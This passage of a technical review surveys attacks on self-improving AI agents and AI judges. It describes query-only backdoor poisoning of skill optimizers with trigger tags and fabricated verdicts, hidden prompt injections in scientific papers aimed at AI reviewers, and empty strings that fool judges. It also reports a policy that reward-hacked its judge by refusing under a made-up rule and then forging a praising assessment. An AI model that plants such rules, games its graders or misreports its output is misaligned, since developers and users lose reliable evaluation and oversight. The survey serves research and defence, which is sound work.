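Koh and colleagues repeated the attack on SpreadsheetBench, a benchmark in which the agent edits a workbook following written instructions. The attacker wanted the agent to do the requested work and also write "COBALT VERIFIED" in cell C2 of the first sheet whenever the instructions contained a certain tag. They poisoned 20 of the 80 training tasks by adding the tag to the instructions and the text to the reference workbook.

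This time the attack failed. None of the three final skills contained the exact rule, and the agent did not write the text in any of the 120 tagged test tasks. In separate runs, Koh and colleagues also poisoned a quarter of the validation tasks, but again no final skill contained the exact rule.

The first bottleneck was the proposal stage. The optimizer's input contained the tag, the text and the cell, but it was instructed to write general rules and not to hard-code values such as cell addresses or expected results, so it left out the details the attack needed. The SearchQA instructions also discourage task-specific values, but do not list these examples. When Koh and colleagues changed the instruction to allow exact values that recur across several workbooks, the optimizer proposed the exact rule in all three runs.

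With that change in place, the edit budget kept the planted rule out in two of three runs. In those two, the optimizer proposed more edits than the budget allowed and ranked the rule too low to keep. In the third, few enough edits remained after merging that they all fit within the budget, so the optimizer added the rule without ranking it. The final skill from that run wrote the attacker's text in 32 of 40 tagged workbooks and in none of the 40 clean ones.

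Neither bottleneck was designed as a defence, and the second disappeared whenever the optimizer had few other edits to make. It is also unclear how much of the failure was due to the spreadsheets themselves, because the SearchQA runs had 40 training steps and used the protected block, while the spreadsheet runs had only eight steps and did not use it.

### Planting a rule with queries alone

Koh and colleagues' attacker writes both a question and its reference answer. Luo, Wang and Shu (2026), in *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning*, study an attacker who can only send queries and read the responses, as a customer would. In their setup, the reference answers are all correct and the evaluator works as intended.

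In the text tasks, the trigger is a label in the query. When the label appears, the attacker wants the agent to add a line after its answer containing an identifier from the query. In the spreadsheet tasks, the trigger is a worksheet with a particular name, and the attacker wants the agent to copy the identifier into a certain cell. These are harmless stand-ins for actions such as leaking details of a document or changing the account number on an invoice. The agent still does the requested work correctly, so an evaluator that checks only that work has nothing to penalise.

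The attack works because the optimizer learns from records of what the agent did. The attacker cannot edit those records but can influence what the agent does. Each hostile query contains made-up verdicts on earlier answers, in which the extra line was accepted when the label was present and rejected when it was absent. The agent can work out from these when to add the line. The attacker also uses the query to ask the agent to state the rule before starting the task, so that the rule appears clearly in the record. The attacker repeats this across different tasks, mixed with ordinary ones, so that the rule looks like a general lesson.

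All three elements of the attack contributed to its success. The full attack succeeded about half the time in this part of the study. The rate fell to 32% without the made-up verdicts, to 38% without the stated rule, and to 37% with a single task repeated throughout. The verdicts resemble the fake scores that Zhao and colleagues put inside queries, but the verdicts first change how the agent behaves, and the optimizer then learns from that behaviour.

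Luo and colleagues tested the attack on SkillOpt and on Trace2Skill, a system that draws lessons from each record separately and then merges them. They counted an attack as successful only when the agent both did the original task correctly and carried out the attacker's action. OfficeQA, the third benchmark, consists of questions about documents.

| Model | SearchQA, SkillOpt | OfficeQA, SkillOpt | SpreadsheetBench, SkillOpt | Average, SkillOpt | Average, Trace2Skill |
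|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 63.3% | 41.7% | 31.7% | 45.6% | 51.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 91.7% | 56.7% | 51.7% | 66.7% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.7% | 53.3% | 61.7% | 70.6% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.0% | 65.0% | 50.0% | 70.0% | 70.6% |

With GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded about 70% of the time on both systems, and 95% of the time on SearchQA. The rule fired more often than that, because an attack counts as a failure if the model answers the original task incorrectly. On SkillOpt, GPT-5.5 completed 71.7% of the triggered tasks correctly, and it carried out the attacker's action in nearly all of those.

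SkillOpt's gate gave no consistent protection. Compared with Trace2Skill, which has no such gate, the attack worked better on SkillOpt with two of the models and worse or about the same with the other two. This makes sense because the gate measures whether answers are correct, and the attacker's action leaves them correct.

Sending queries was also nearly as effective as editing the skill directly. When Luo and colleagues wrote the rule into the file themselves, the Qwen model both followed it and completed the task 51.7% of the time. With the query attack, the rate was 45.6% on SkillOpt and 51.1% on Trace2Skill.

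In the main runs, half of the 40 training records came from hostile queries, but 5 hostile records out of 40 still gave an average success rate of 39.4% on SkillOpt. The rule also lasted through further training on honest tasks, with the success rate remaining between 42% and 47% after up to five more rounds.

Luo and colleagues report accuracy on tasks without the trigger, but not how often the attacker's action appeared there. An extra line does not make an answer wrong, so the rule could have activated on these tasks without lowering accuracy. Koh and colleagues counted false activations in their own attack and found none.

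An attacker also needs a system that learns from strangers' queries. SkillOpt has to score every attempt. The benchmark tasks in this experiment came with reference answers, but customers' queries do not, so in production the operator would need another way to score attempts at them before the system could learn from them.

Even so, this is the strongest evidence against treating inputs as the safe channel. The verdicts were accurate but covered only the original task, and the optimizer learned the attacker's rule from the rest of the record.

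### Why two tests of the query attack disagree

Koh and colleagues tried the query attack on SpreadsheetBench too, and it failed on all 120 triggered tasks. Luo and colleagues had reported success rates of 32% to 62% on the same benchmark with SkillOpt.

The most likely explanation is that Koh and colleagues tested a weaker attack. Their hostile queries contained the tag and a direct request to write the text in a cell, but no made-up verdicts and no request that the agent state a rule. Luo and colleagues tested something similar as a baseline, with training records that included the trigger and the action together but didn't explain the connection. On SkillOpt with the Qwen model, this baseline succeeded only 6.1% of the time across the three benchmarks, although it also had half as many updates as the full attack.

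The figure of 120 makes the failure look more conclusive than it is. All the test tasks in a run use the same skill, so there were only three attempts to plant the rule. Three failures in a row would not be surprising for an attack this weak.

A third group, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), has since tested the full attack in *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor*. Using Kimi-K2.5, they reported a 97.3% success rate on SpreadsheetBench with SkillOpt. Across twelve combinations of system and benchmark, the success rate ranged from 0% to 97.3% and averaged 37.6%.

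| | Original experiment | Experiment with no successes | Later re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile queries contain | Made-up verdicts and a request to state the rule | The tag and a direct request | Made-up verdicts and a statement of the rule |
| Action the attacker wants | Copy an identifier into a named cell | Write a fixed text in cell C2 | Copy an identifier into another sheet |
| Model | Four models, including GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Kimi-K2.5 |
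| Hostile training tasks | 20 of 40 | 20 of 80 | 20 of 60 |
| Success on SpreadsheetBench | 32% to 62% | 0% | 97% |

The re-run does not fully settle the question, because the two teams used different versions of SkillOpt. Lin and colleagues' version accepts an update that leaves the score unchanged, whereas Yang and colleagues' version rejects it. An action that does not affect correctness will often leave the score unchanged, so accepting such updates helps the attacker. The two teams also cite different papers as the source of SkillOpt, so their systems may differ in other ways.

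The choice of action may matter too. A fixed text in a fixed cell is what SkillOpt's instructions tell the optimizer to leave out. "Copy the current identifier" sounds more like a general procedure, even though it also specifies where to put the identifier. The amount of hostile material is a less convincing explanation. The original experiment and the unsuccessful one each showed the optimizer 80 hostile records in total, although the unsuccessful one mixed them with more honest records.

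The test environments also differed. In an early spreadsheet run, Koh and colleagues saw apparent activations, but the agent could open experiment files that contained the target text. The activations disappeared once the researchers removed access to those files, so they ran the final tests in isolated workspaces. Luo and colleagues say their test prompts never revealed the rule, but they do not describe similar isolation. A leak probably does not explain their results, since skills trained without the attack never produced the attacker's action.

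The failed test is therefore weak evidence about the full query attack. It also does not show that answer keys are more vulnerable, because poisoned reference answers also scored 0 out of 120 in the same comparison. Both attacks do well on SearchQA, but neither group compared them directly there.

### Other attacks through experience

Some attackers can submit complete records of past work, for instance as users of a service that pools everyone's sessions. In *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that 3 such records in a batch of 30 were usually enough to plant a rule in the new skill. The rule appeared in 546 of 600 trials with SkillClaw, which pools sessions from many users, and in 369 of 600 with Trace2Skill. They had switched off SkillClaw's optional quality checks. They checked only the text of the skill, so it is unknown how often an agent would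 have obeyed the rule. Deleting the hostile records afterwards may not help, because *SkillJack* (2026), from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, describes planted behaviour that persists after its source records are removed.

Making an agent give wrong answers should be harder than making it add something to right ones, because an uncompromised evaluator penalises wrong answers. To get wrong answers, Lin and colleagues falsified the reference answers as well as the queries. Their attack, BadEvolve, repeatedly tests the hostile instruction on a copy of the target system and rewrites it. On a benchmark of questions about tables, one self-improving agent running Kimi-K2.5 gave wrong answers to 80.0% of the questions it could otherwise answer correctly when the trigger appeared. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figure was 54.1%.

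BadEvolve also got around the kind of ranking step that had stopped the spreadsheet attack. In one case, SkillOpt dropped a planted rule because the rule didn't affect whether answers were correct. BadEvolve then described the rule as part of the procedure for reading a table, and it entered the skill in four of five runs, up from two. A repeat of the test gave three of five, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

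In *OEP*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) made an agent give wrong answers without falsifying any reference answers. Their attacker submits unusual problems with correct solutions, whose methods work on those problems but not on ordinary ones. Each comes with a warning that failing to use the method would have terrible consequences. When the agent later reflects on these cases, it may write itself a rule to use the method much more widely. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of an agent running GPT-5.4 fell from 98.9% to 28.6%.

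The attack depended mostly on the warning. In tests with GPT-4o, it succeeded 59% of the time with the warning and 15% without it. When a second language model screened the material for harmful or false content, the attack still succeeded 40% of the time, because the solutions were correct and the warnings sounded plausible. However, the attack was weak when hostile cases made up only a small share of what the agent reflected on at one time.

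A gate like SkillOpt's, with unpoisoned validation answers, would probably catch a rule that does this much damage to ordinary work. It would be much less likely to catch the extra line in Luo and colleagues' attack, because that line leaves every answer correct.

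## AI judges misled by the text they grade

SkillOpt could check most answers against a stored key. Essays, paper reviews and long proofs have no such key, so developers often use a language model to judge them, and that model must read whatever an attacker submits.

### How a judge works

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey of 45 papers, describe a judge as a function:

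$$R = P_\theta(X_n, C)$$

$X_n$ is the set of $n$ texts to grade, and $C$ is the context, meaning the instructions, scoring rubric and any worked examples. $P_\theta$ is the language model and $R$ is its verdict. With one text the verdict is usually a score, with two it is a preference, and with more it is a ranking.

The harness pastes the instructions and the texts to be graded into one prompt, which the model processes as a single sequence, even though the formula keeps them separate. Like the tags around queries, markers around the graded text do not force the model to treat it only as material to grade. A judge may follow an instruction it finds in an essay, which can't happen with a program that only checks whether two numbers are equal.

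The text an AI judge grades can mislead it in three ways. Judges have stable biases, such as a preference for neat formatting. They sometimes follow instructions that an author has planted in the text. Some also give high marks to strings that contain no answer.

### Stable biases

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 AI judges across about 541,000 judgments. To measure position bias, they showed each pair of answers in both orders and recorded how far the first position's share of wins differed from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, which means Qwen chose one of the two positions about 69% of the time. Newer models were not always less biased, as GPT-5.4, from March 2026, had a gap of 8.3 points.

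The two judges with the worst position bias also scored above 0.95 out of 1 for consistency when they regraded the same items. Asking such a judge the same question several times therefore won't reveal the bias or average it out.

Evidence on whether judges favour longer answers is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and its chance of winning, below 0.011 for every judge. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared answers with versions expanded to nearly three times their length, which an unbiased judge should call a tie. Llama 3.3 70B preferred the longer version by a net 44 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 40, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter one by 12.

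Both studies included Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so their results probably disagree because they used different measurements. Real answers differ in many ways besides length, which can hide a bias toward padding. Soumik's test is closer to an improvement loop, because an optimizer can add padding without changing anything else.

The largest bias Soumik found was for style. When two answers had the same content, four of the five judges preferred the one formatted with headings and bullet points by a net 40 to 76 points, while GPT-4o preferred it by 10. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for those four judges. The human sample is tiny, but readability alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

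Developers can reduce some of this bias. In Soumik's best method, the judge reasoned step by step, gave rubric scores, and compared each pair of answers in both orders, with a tie recorded if the two verdicts differed. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human raters by 11.5 points, to 69.5%. Swapping the order cancels a preference for the first or second answer, but not a preference for bullet points, because the answer with bullet points has them in either position.

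Averaging over a large validation set does not remove a bias that shifts every score in the same direction. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that a model trained on a judge's scores may learn to exploit such biases instead of improving. In production, an optimizer of contract-review prompts learned which phrases its judge scored highly.

### Instructions planted in the text

In prompt injection, an author deliberately writes something into the graded text that the judge treats as part of its instructions. A stable bias, by contrast, is accidental, and an author may or may not exploit it. By 2024, researchers had found phrases of as few as four words that made several judges, including GPT-3.5, give top marks to almost any text.

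In a broader 2025 test, summarised by Al Masoud and colleagues, Maloyan and Namiot tried several injection methods on five models and four grading tasks. Average success rates were 50% to 68% against open models and 27% to 44% against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. A method that searched for better wording by trial and error did best, reaching 73.8% against one small open model. A plain order to ignore the rubric worked better than an attack that gave the judge a large number of complicated words.

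The proprietary models in that test are now several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Developers have since trained many models to prioritize the operator's instructions over text from other sources, but a more recent experiment (described below) shows that this training does not reliably protect a judge.

Few outsiders could edit an AI judge's rubric, but an attacker who can doesn't need to hide anything in the graded text. Al Masoud and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which small changes to a rubric's wording cut a judge's accuracy by up to 27.9% on questions about harmfulness, while the judge still did well on the benchmark used to check it. Independent evaluators rated the altered rubrics higher than the originals.

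### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

In July 2025, reporters at Nikkei Asia found instructions to AI reviewers in 17 preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. *AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Only Positive Comments* (Crouse, 2025) reports that authors from 14 institutions in eight countries had hidden the instructions in white text or a tiny font. A person reading the paper sees nothing unusual, but if a reviewer gives the file to a chatbot, the chatbot also receives the request for a favourable review.

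Universities disagreed about how serious it was to hide instructions for AI reviewers in papers. The Decoder reported that a professor at KAIST in South Korea called the practice unacceptable and announced that one paper would be withdrawn, while Waseda University in Japan defended it as a response to reviewers who use AI. ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, now classifies hidden instructions as research misconduct, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026). The paper also cites a 2025 experiment in which hidden instructions raised acceptance scores to nearly 100% with the most susceptible models.

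Such an attack works only if the text reaches the judge. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) added hidden instructions to the conclusions of rejected papers and recompiled the files. One of the review systems usually cuts off the conclusion because its input length is limited, so the researchers had to insert the instructions into its input by hand. The rejected papers also scored above the borderline for acceptance even without the hidden instructions, perhaps because their authors had improved them before posting. That leaves less room for a hidden instruction to raise the score.

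Measurements from 2026 suggest that authors can raise AI review scores by rewording a paper, without using hidden text. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes an experiment in which rewriting papers without changing their science raised scores by 0.45 points on average. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026), researchers rephrased only the abstract, without knowing which model would review the paper, and the AI reviewers gave higher scores overall and for soundness and significance.

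*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) finds that asking a language model once to rewrite a paper is enough to mislead an AI reviewer, and calls this "paper laundering." Conferences can ban hidden instructions and scan for white text, but a laundered paper contains no hidden text to find. It also breaks no rule, because conferences generally allow authors to polish their prose with AI.

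Authors can also automate the search for wording that scores well. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) describes earlier work by Kaneko, who repeatedly paraphrased an abstract and used the AI reviewer's scores to choose the next version, using more than 2,000 model calls per paper. This is an improvement loop in which the paper is the candidate and the AI reviewer is the only evaluator.

### High marks for empty answers

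Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that attacked TextGrad, found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that responses with no content can fool AI judges. The judges received a question, the correct answer and a response, and had to decide whether the response matched the correct answer. The researchers tested ten such responses, including punctuation marks and short phrases that announce a solution without giving one, on each of five sets of questions, three of them in mathematics.

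The table shows how often each judge accepted an empty response as correct. The last column gives the rate for the most effective string on the most vulnerable question set.

| Judge | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
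| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained to resist | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These mistakes are surprising because the judge was given the correct answer. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models had low error rates and judged well, while the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models accepted more empty responses.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues suspect that large models solve the question themselves, then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the response they were supposed to grade. They tested this by removing the question from the prompt. Qwen2.5-72B's average error rate fell from 87.6% to zero on a set of school arithmetic problems and from 54.0% to zero on competition mathematics, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended questions. The mathematics results fit this explanation well, but something else must be causing errors on the open-ended questions.

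The researchers discovered the problem by accident while training a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, the model answered with the same empty opening phrase 94% of the time, and most of its other responses were similar. The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct.

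Response length and the policy's distance from its starting point showed that the training had failed, even though the judge's scores made it look successful. The distance rose sharply despite a small penalty for it in the training objective.

### Judges that change their verdict when challenged

A judge may also change its verdict in response to what happens afterward. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini choose between two answers to each of 100 prompts. The judges changed 2 of 200 verdicts when asked the identical question again, and none after a neutral request to reconsider.

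When a follow-up message argued for the answer the judge had rejected, 49% of the verdicts changed. Claiming that outside experts disagreed was the most effective approach, changing 74% of verdicts and lowering the judges' agreement with human raters from 67% to 48%. The judges' confidence ratings didn't help predict which verdicts would hold, because they were all between 70 and 100 out of 100.

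A second test suggests that people can't simply talk a judge into any verdict. In this test, the message argued for an answer chosen without regard to the judge's verdict, so it agreed with the judge about half the time. Judges changed their verdicts 19.4% of the time, with no net movement towards the answer the message favoured. If a neutral request again changed nothing, these figures imply that judges reversed their verdicts about 18% of the time when the message opposed them and about 21% of the time when it supported them.

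The judges therefore seem to have reacted more to being challenged than to the content of the challenge. It is unclear why opposing messages changed 49% of verdicts in one test and only about 18% in the other. Both judges date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

This weakness matters when an agent can dispute its grade or ask for a second look. Many loops avoid it because the judge gives one verdict, with no discussion afterward. In the rest, developers can prevent it by grading every submission in a fresh conversation.

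### What changes inside a loop

Suppose one output in a thousand contains a pattern that fools the judge. A developer who checks the judge on 100 outputs has about a 10% chance of seeing the pattern. In a training run that grades a million outputs, it will appear about a thousand times, and each time the algorithm will make it more likely to appear again. A judge's failure rate on ordinary text can therefore be a very poor guide to how it will perform in a training loop.

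In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show that AI judges can be misled by the text they grade. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the "gold standard", treating its scores as correct. They trained smaller judges on those scores, trained policies against the smaller judges, and had gpt-oss-120b grade the policies' answers. Some of the smaller judges scored an answer immediately, while others were trained on gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring.

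The reward was not simply the score, an integer from 0 to 9, that the judge considered most likely. It was the average over all possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each:

$$s = \sum_{x=0}^{9} x\,p(x)$$

A policy therefore earns reward for making a higher score slightly more likely, even if the judge's most likely score stays the same. This helps training, but it also lets the policy gradually learn to exploit a weakness in the judge.

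| Small judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's final score for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with detailed rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, not taught by gpt-oss-120b | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, taught by gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, taught by gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | High |

(B stands for billion parameters. Agreement is on a scale where 100 is perfect.)

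Every policy ended up with high rewards from the judge it trained against. When the judges scored immediately, gpt-oss-120b's scores for the policies rose for a while and then collapsed, which is ordinary reward hacking. The judges taught to reason seemed to have solved the problem, because gpt-oss-120b's scores kept rising.

When Liu and colleagues read outputs from one of these policies, they found that it had learned to fool both judges. Asked for an essay on good habits, it refused, citing a made-up rule against writing essays. It then wrote a marker suggesting that its response had ended, followed by what looked like an assessment praising the refusal. All 100 outputs they inspected used this strategy, a form of prompt injection that the policy learned without anyone designing it, because it raised the reward.

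The strategy also worked on a judge that played no part in the experiment. On a public creative writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, this policy beat the baseline model about 90% of the time, though it was built on a model of only 8 billion parameters. It ranked just behind OpenAI's o3 and ahead of Gemini 2.5. Policies built on two other models did not do as well, so the effect depends partly on the model being trained.

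No one could have foreseen the reward hacking from the agreement figures. The judge with detailed rubrics had the highest agreement of the five but still led to obvious reward hacking. Liu and colleagues measured agreement on 738 examples. The scores from gpt-oss-120b began to climb steeply only after roughly 700 to 1,000 training steps, when the judge had already graded at least 700,000 outputs.

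### Errors designed to escape a judge

An AI judge that ignores every planted instruction can still miss an error in an argument. Shabadi, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Strategies To Break Judges*, built a loop to find errors that judges miss in mathematical proofs. One AI agent inserts a small logical error into a correct proof, another confirms that the error is real, and a judge lists every flaw it can find in the altered proof. The first agent is told whether the judge caught the error and tries again, up to 25 times per proof. Another agent then turns the record of all the attempts into a short guide to getting errors past the judge.

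The researchers gave this guide to fresh agents working on new proofs. The guide made the judge 1.5 times as likely to miss an error when GPT-5.6 Sol filled all the roles, and 3.5 times as likely when Claude Opus 5 did. The judges did well on olympiad problems but worse on research papers. On the three harder collections of texts, with and without the guide combined, 55 of 192 errors went undetected in at least one of three GPT-5.6 Sol reviews.

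The errors that got past the judges were subtle. One dropped a condition from a definition early in a paper, so the definition sounded right but covered too many cases. Another treated a rounded number as exact in a formula where the rounding mattered. Judges were much better at spotting reversed inequalities and internal contradictions, and the guides included instructions for the agents to avoid those.

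These results warrant caution because an AI agent decided which errors were real, and the researchers checked only ten of its decisions by hand for each model. Errors also counted if they broke one step of the argument but left the conclusion true. Missing such errors may not harm a loop that only needs true conclusions, but it would harm one meant to produce valid proofs.

The experiment still shows how quickly an optimizer can learn a judge's weaknesses from its verdicts alone, without access to its weights. What the agents learned on one set of proofs carried over to another.

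### Which defences help

The best result for adversarial training comes from Zhao, Liu and colleagues. They cut 20,000 AI-written solutions down to their first sentences, labelled these fragments as wrong, and added them to a judge's training data. The retrained judge almost never accepted an empty response (see the table of empty responses), although none of the ten test strings had appeared in the new training examples. It also agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did.

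This is an easy fix for a known weakness. But the test used a fixed list of strings, all of which, like the training fragments, had no content. The test doesn't show whether the fix works against an invented rule followed by fake praise, which a policy found when it could keep searching.

Asking the judge to reason before scoring has mixed effects. When Zhao, Liu and colleagues combined written reasoning with a majority vote over five attempts, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 5.3% of empty responses on one set of general questions, down from 51.4%. On school arithmetic, however, its rate rose from 87.6% to 95.5%, and the 7-billion-parameter model's rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. Voting can't be expected to remove a model's blind spots, because all five attempts share them.

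More reasoning did not make the proof judges reliable either. Shabadi and colleagues took 12 of the errors that were most successful at getting past each model's judge and reran the judge at the highest reasoning setting. GPT-5.6 Sol still missed about half of them, and Claude Opus 5 missed all of them in the runs that finished. The researchers chose these errors because they were hard to catch, so the judges would miss typical errors less often.

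Warnings in the judge's prompt did little to stop a trained policy from manipulating it. Liu and colleagues included rules against manipulation from the start, then added more aimed at the exact strategy they had found. The strategy still misled gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had trained to resist prompt injection.

Panels of different models are harder to mislead than single judges. In tests by Maloyan and Namiot, attackers evaded individual defences 32% to 67% of the time, but a panel of seven dissimilar models cut the attackers' success rate to as low as 10% to 19%. An attack has to mislead most of the panel, and models from different developers make somewhat different mistakes.

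The two models also miss many of the same errors. Shabadi and colleagues took 40 of the most successful errors aimed at each model and showed them to the other. GPT-5.6 Sol missed 22 of the 40 errors aimed at Claude Opus 5, and Opus missed 10 of the 40 aimed at GPT-5.6 Sol. A second judge would therefore have caught many of the errors that the first missed, but far from all. If a panel of judges were used in a loop, the optimizer would also receive the panel's verdict as feedback and could start searching for text that fools the majority.

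People exposed the fake refusals with a much simpler check, which was to read 100 outputs. Anyone who reads a refusal to write an essay about good habits can see that the policy is broken, even if three different judges rate the refusal highly. Reading a sample would catch empty responses just as easily. It would help far less in finding a missing condition in a research-level proof, because a human reader would need expertise and a good deal of time to do better than the judge.

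## Reinforcement learning against a faulty or poisoned reward

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, where developers cannot find and delete a bad rule as they could in a prompt or a skill file. They usually have to test the model's behavior to find out what it learned from the feedback.

### How a reward changes the weights

A programmatic verifier, such as a set of unit tests, usually gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. In a popular training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model writes several answers to the same question and the algorithm compares their rewards. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, give the formula for the "advantage" of answer $i$:

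$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G) + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward, $G$ is the number of answers, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If the verifier accepts two answers out of eight, each accepted answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts gets the same advantage as a correct one. If the verifier accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

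Learned reward models add a step. People compare two answers, $y$ and $z$, to the same prompt $x$, and developers fit a reward model $r$ to their choices. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, give the usual assumption about those choices:

$$\Pr(y \text{ preferred to } z) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,z)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, so equal rewards give a 50% chance and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The reward model then scores the policy's answers during training. A false label therefore affects more than its own pair, because it changes the model that scores all later answers. A related method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the policy directly on the labels, without a separate reward model.

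### Random errors and errors in one direction

Let $\rho^+$ be the chance that a verifier accepts a wrong answer and $\rho^-$ the chance that it rejects a correct one. If the errors are otherwise random, the average rewards of correct and wrong answers differ by

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

A perfect verifier has $J = 1$. If both error rates are 20%, correct answers receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.2, so $J = 0.6$. The signal is weaker but still favours correct answers. It carries no information when $J$ is zero, and it favours wrong answers when $J$ is negative.

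Errors have a very different effect when they depend on something the model can control. Suppose a model can approach a problem in three ways. A careful method is correct 60% of the time, a quick guess is correct 20% of the time, and a stock phrase is never correct. At first the model uses the careful method on 30% of problems, guesses on 69% and writes the phrase on 1%. We can roughly imitate training by multiplying each approach's share by its average reward in every round, then rescaling the shares so they add up to 100%.

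| Verifier | Wrong verdicts at the start | Correct answers at the start | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 32% | 57% | 60% |
| Random errors, 20% in each direction | 20% | 32% | 48% | 60% |
| Exact, except that it always accepts the phrase | 1% | 32% | 50% | 9% |

The random errors only slow training. The third verifier starts with far fewer errors, and at first the model improves because the careful method is rewarded more often than guessing. But the phrase is rewarded every time and the careful method only 60% of the time, so the phrase eventually replaces it. The average reward climbs from 0.33 to 0.94, so the run looks successful to the developer. If the verifier accepted the phrase only half the time, the careful method would be rewarded more often and the model would stop using the phrase.

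Gupta and Joshi describe work by Egashira and colleagues, who deliberately added faults to a verifier for arithmetic problems. When the verifier wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", the model's accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training without the fault. When the fault took effect only half the time, the model did not exploit it. Lv and colleagues tested random errors by flipping the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without errors.

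The simple theory does not always hold. In the same experiments, a Llama model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although $J$ was still 0.4. The successes may also be weaker evidence than they appear. A Qwen model trained for mathematics gained 21.4 points from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from accurate ones. Researchers still disagree about why, and some suspect that the model had already seen the test questions. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so some of the apparent tolerance for bad rewards may be specific to that family.

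Some errors follow a pattern but give the model nothing to exploit. Zhu and colleagues replaced reference answers with wrong answers that the model had produced. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the answers and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them. Unlike the tagged questions in the SkillOpt attack, the questions with wrong answers had no shared trigger, so accuracy fell gradually as the number of errors grew.

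Wrongly rejecting correct answers can also change what a model learns, but it usually does less damage. One model learned to answer in Chinese when its checker rejected answers in English.

### Seven faulty verifiers and one exact one

Researchers usually cannot measure the error in a reward because they have no exact correct answer to compare it with. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where the correct answer can be computed. In this task, an access-control policy allows or blocks an action according to ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and any earlier violations. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to work out exactly which features determine each decision.

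The model had to explain decisions by citing features. Its true score combined precision, the share of cited features that matter, with recall, the share of necessary features that it cited. Arunkumar and colleagues built seven faulty verifiers, each with one corrupted scoring stage, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each for 150 steps. The exact verifier also scored every output, but only the control runs were trained on its scores.

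The model's true score was 0.731 before training. Two numbers in the last column are from two runs with different random seeds.

| Verifier used in training | Fault | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Stale policy | One access rule is missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| AI judge | A language model decides which features the explanation cites | 0.865 |
| Coarse categories | Cannot tell some related features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
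| Noise, 5% | Misreads each feature with a 5% chance | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | The same, with a 15% chance | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | The same, with a 30% chance | 0.641 |
| Outcome only | Ignores the reasons and checks the decision | 0.714 |
| Recall only | No penalty for irrelevant features | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | Rewards any list that settles the decision, however padded | 0.667, 0.639 |

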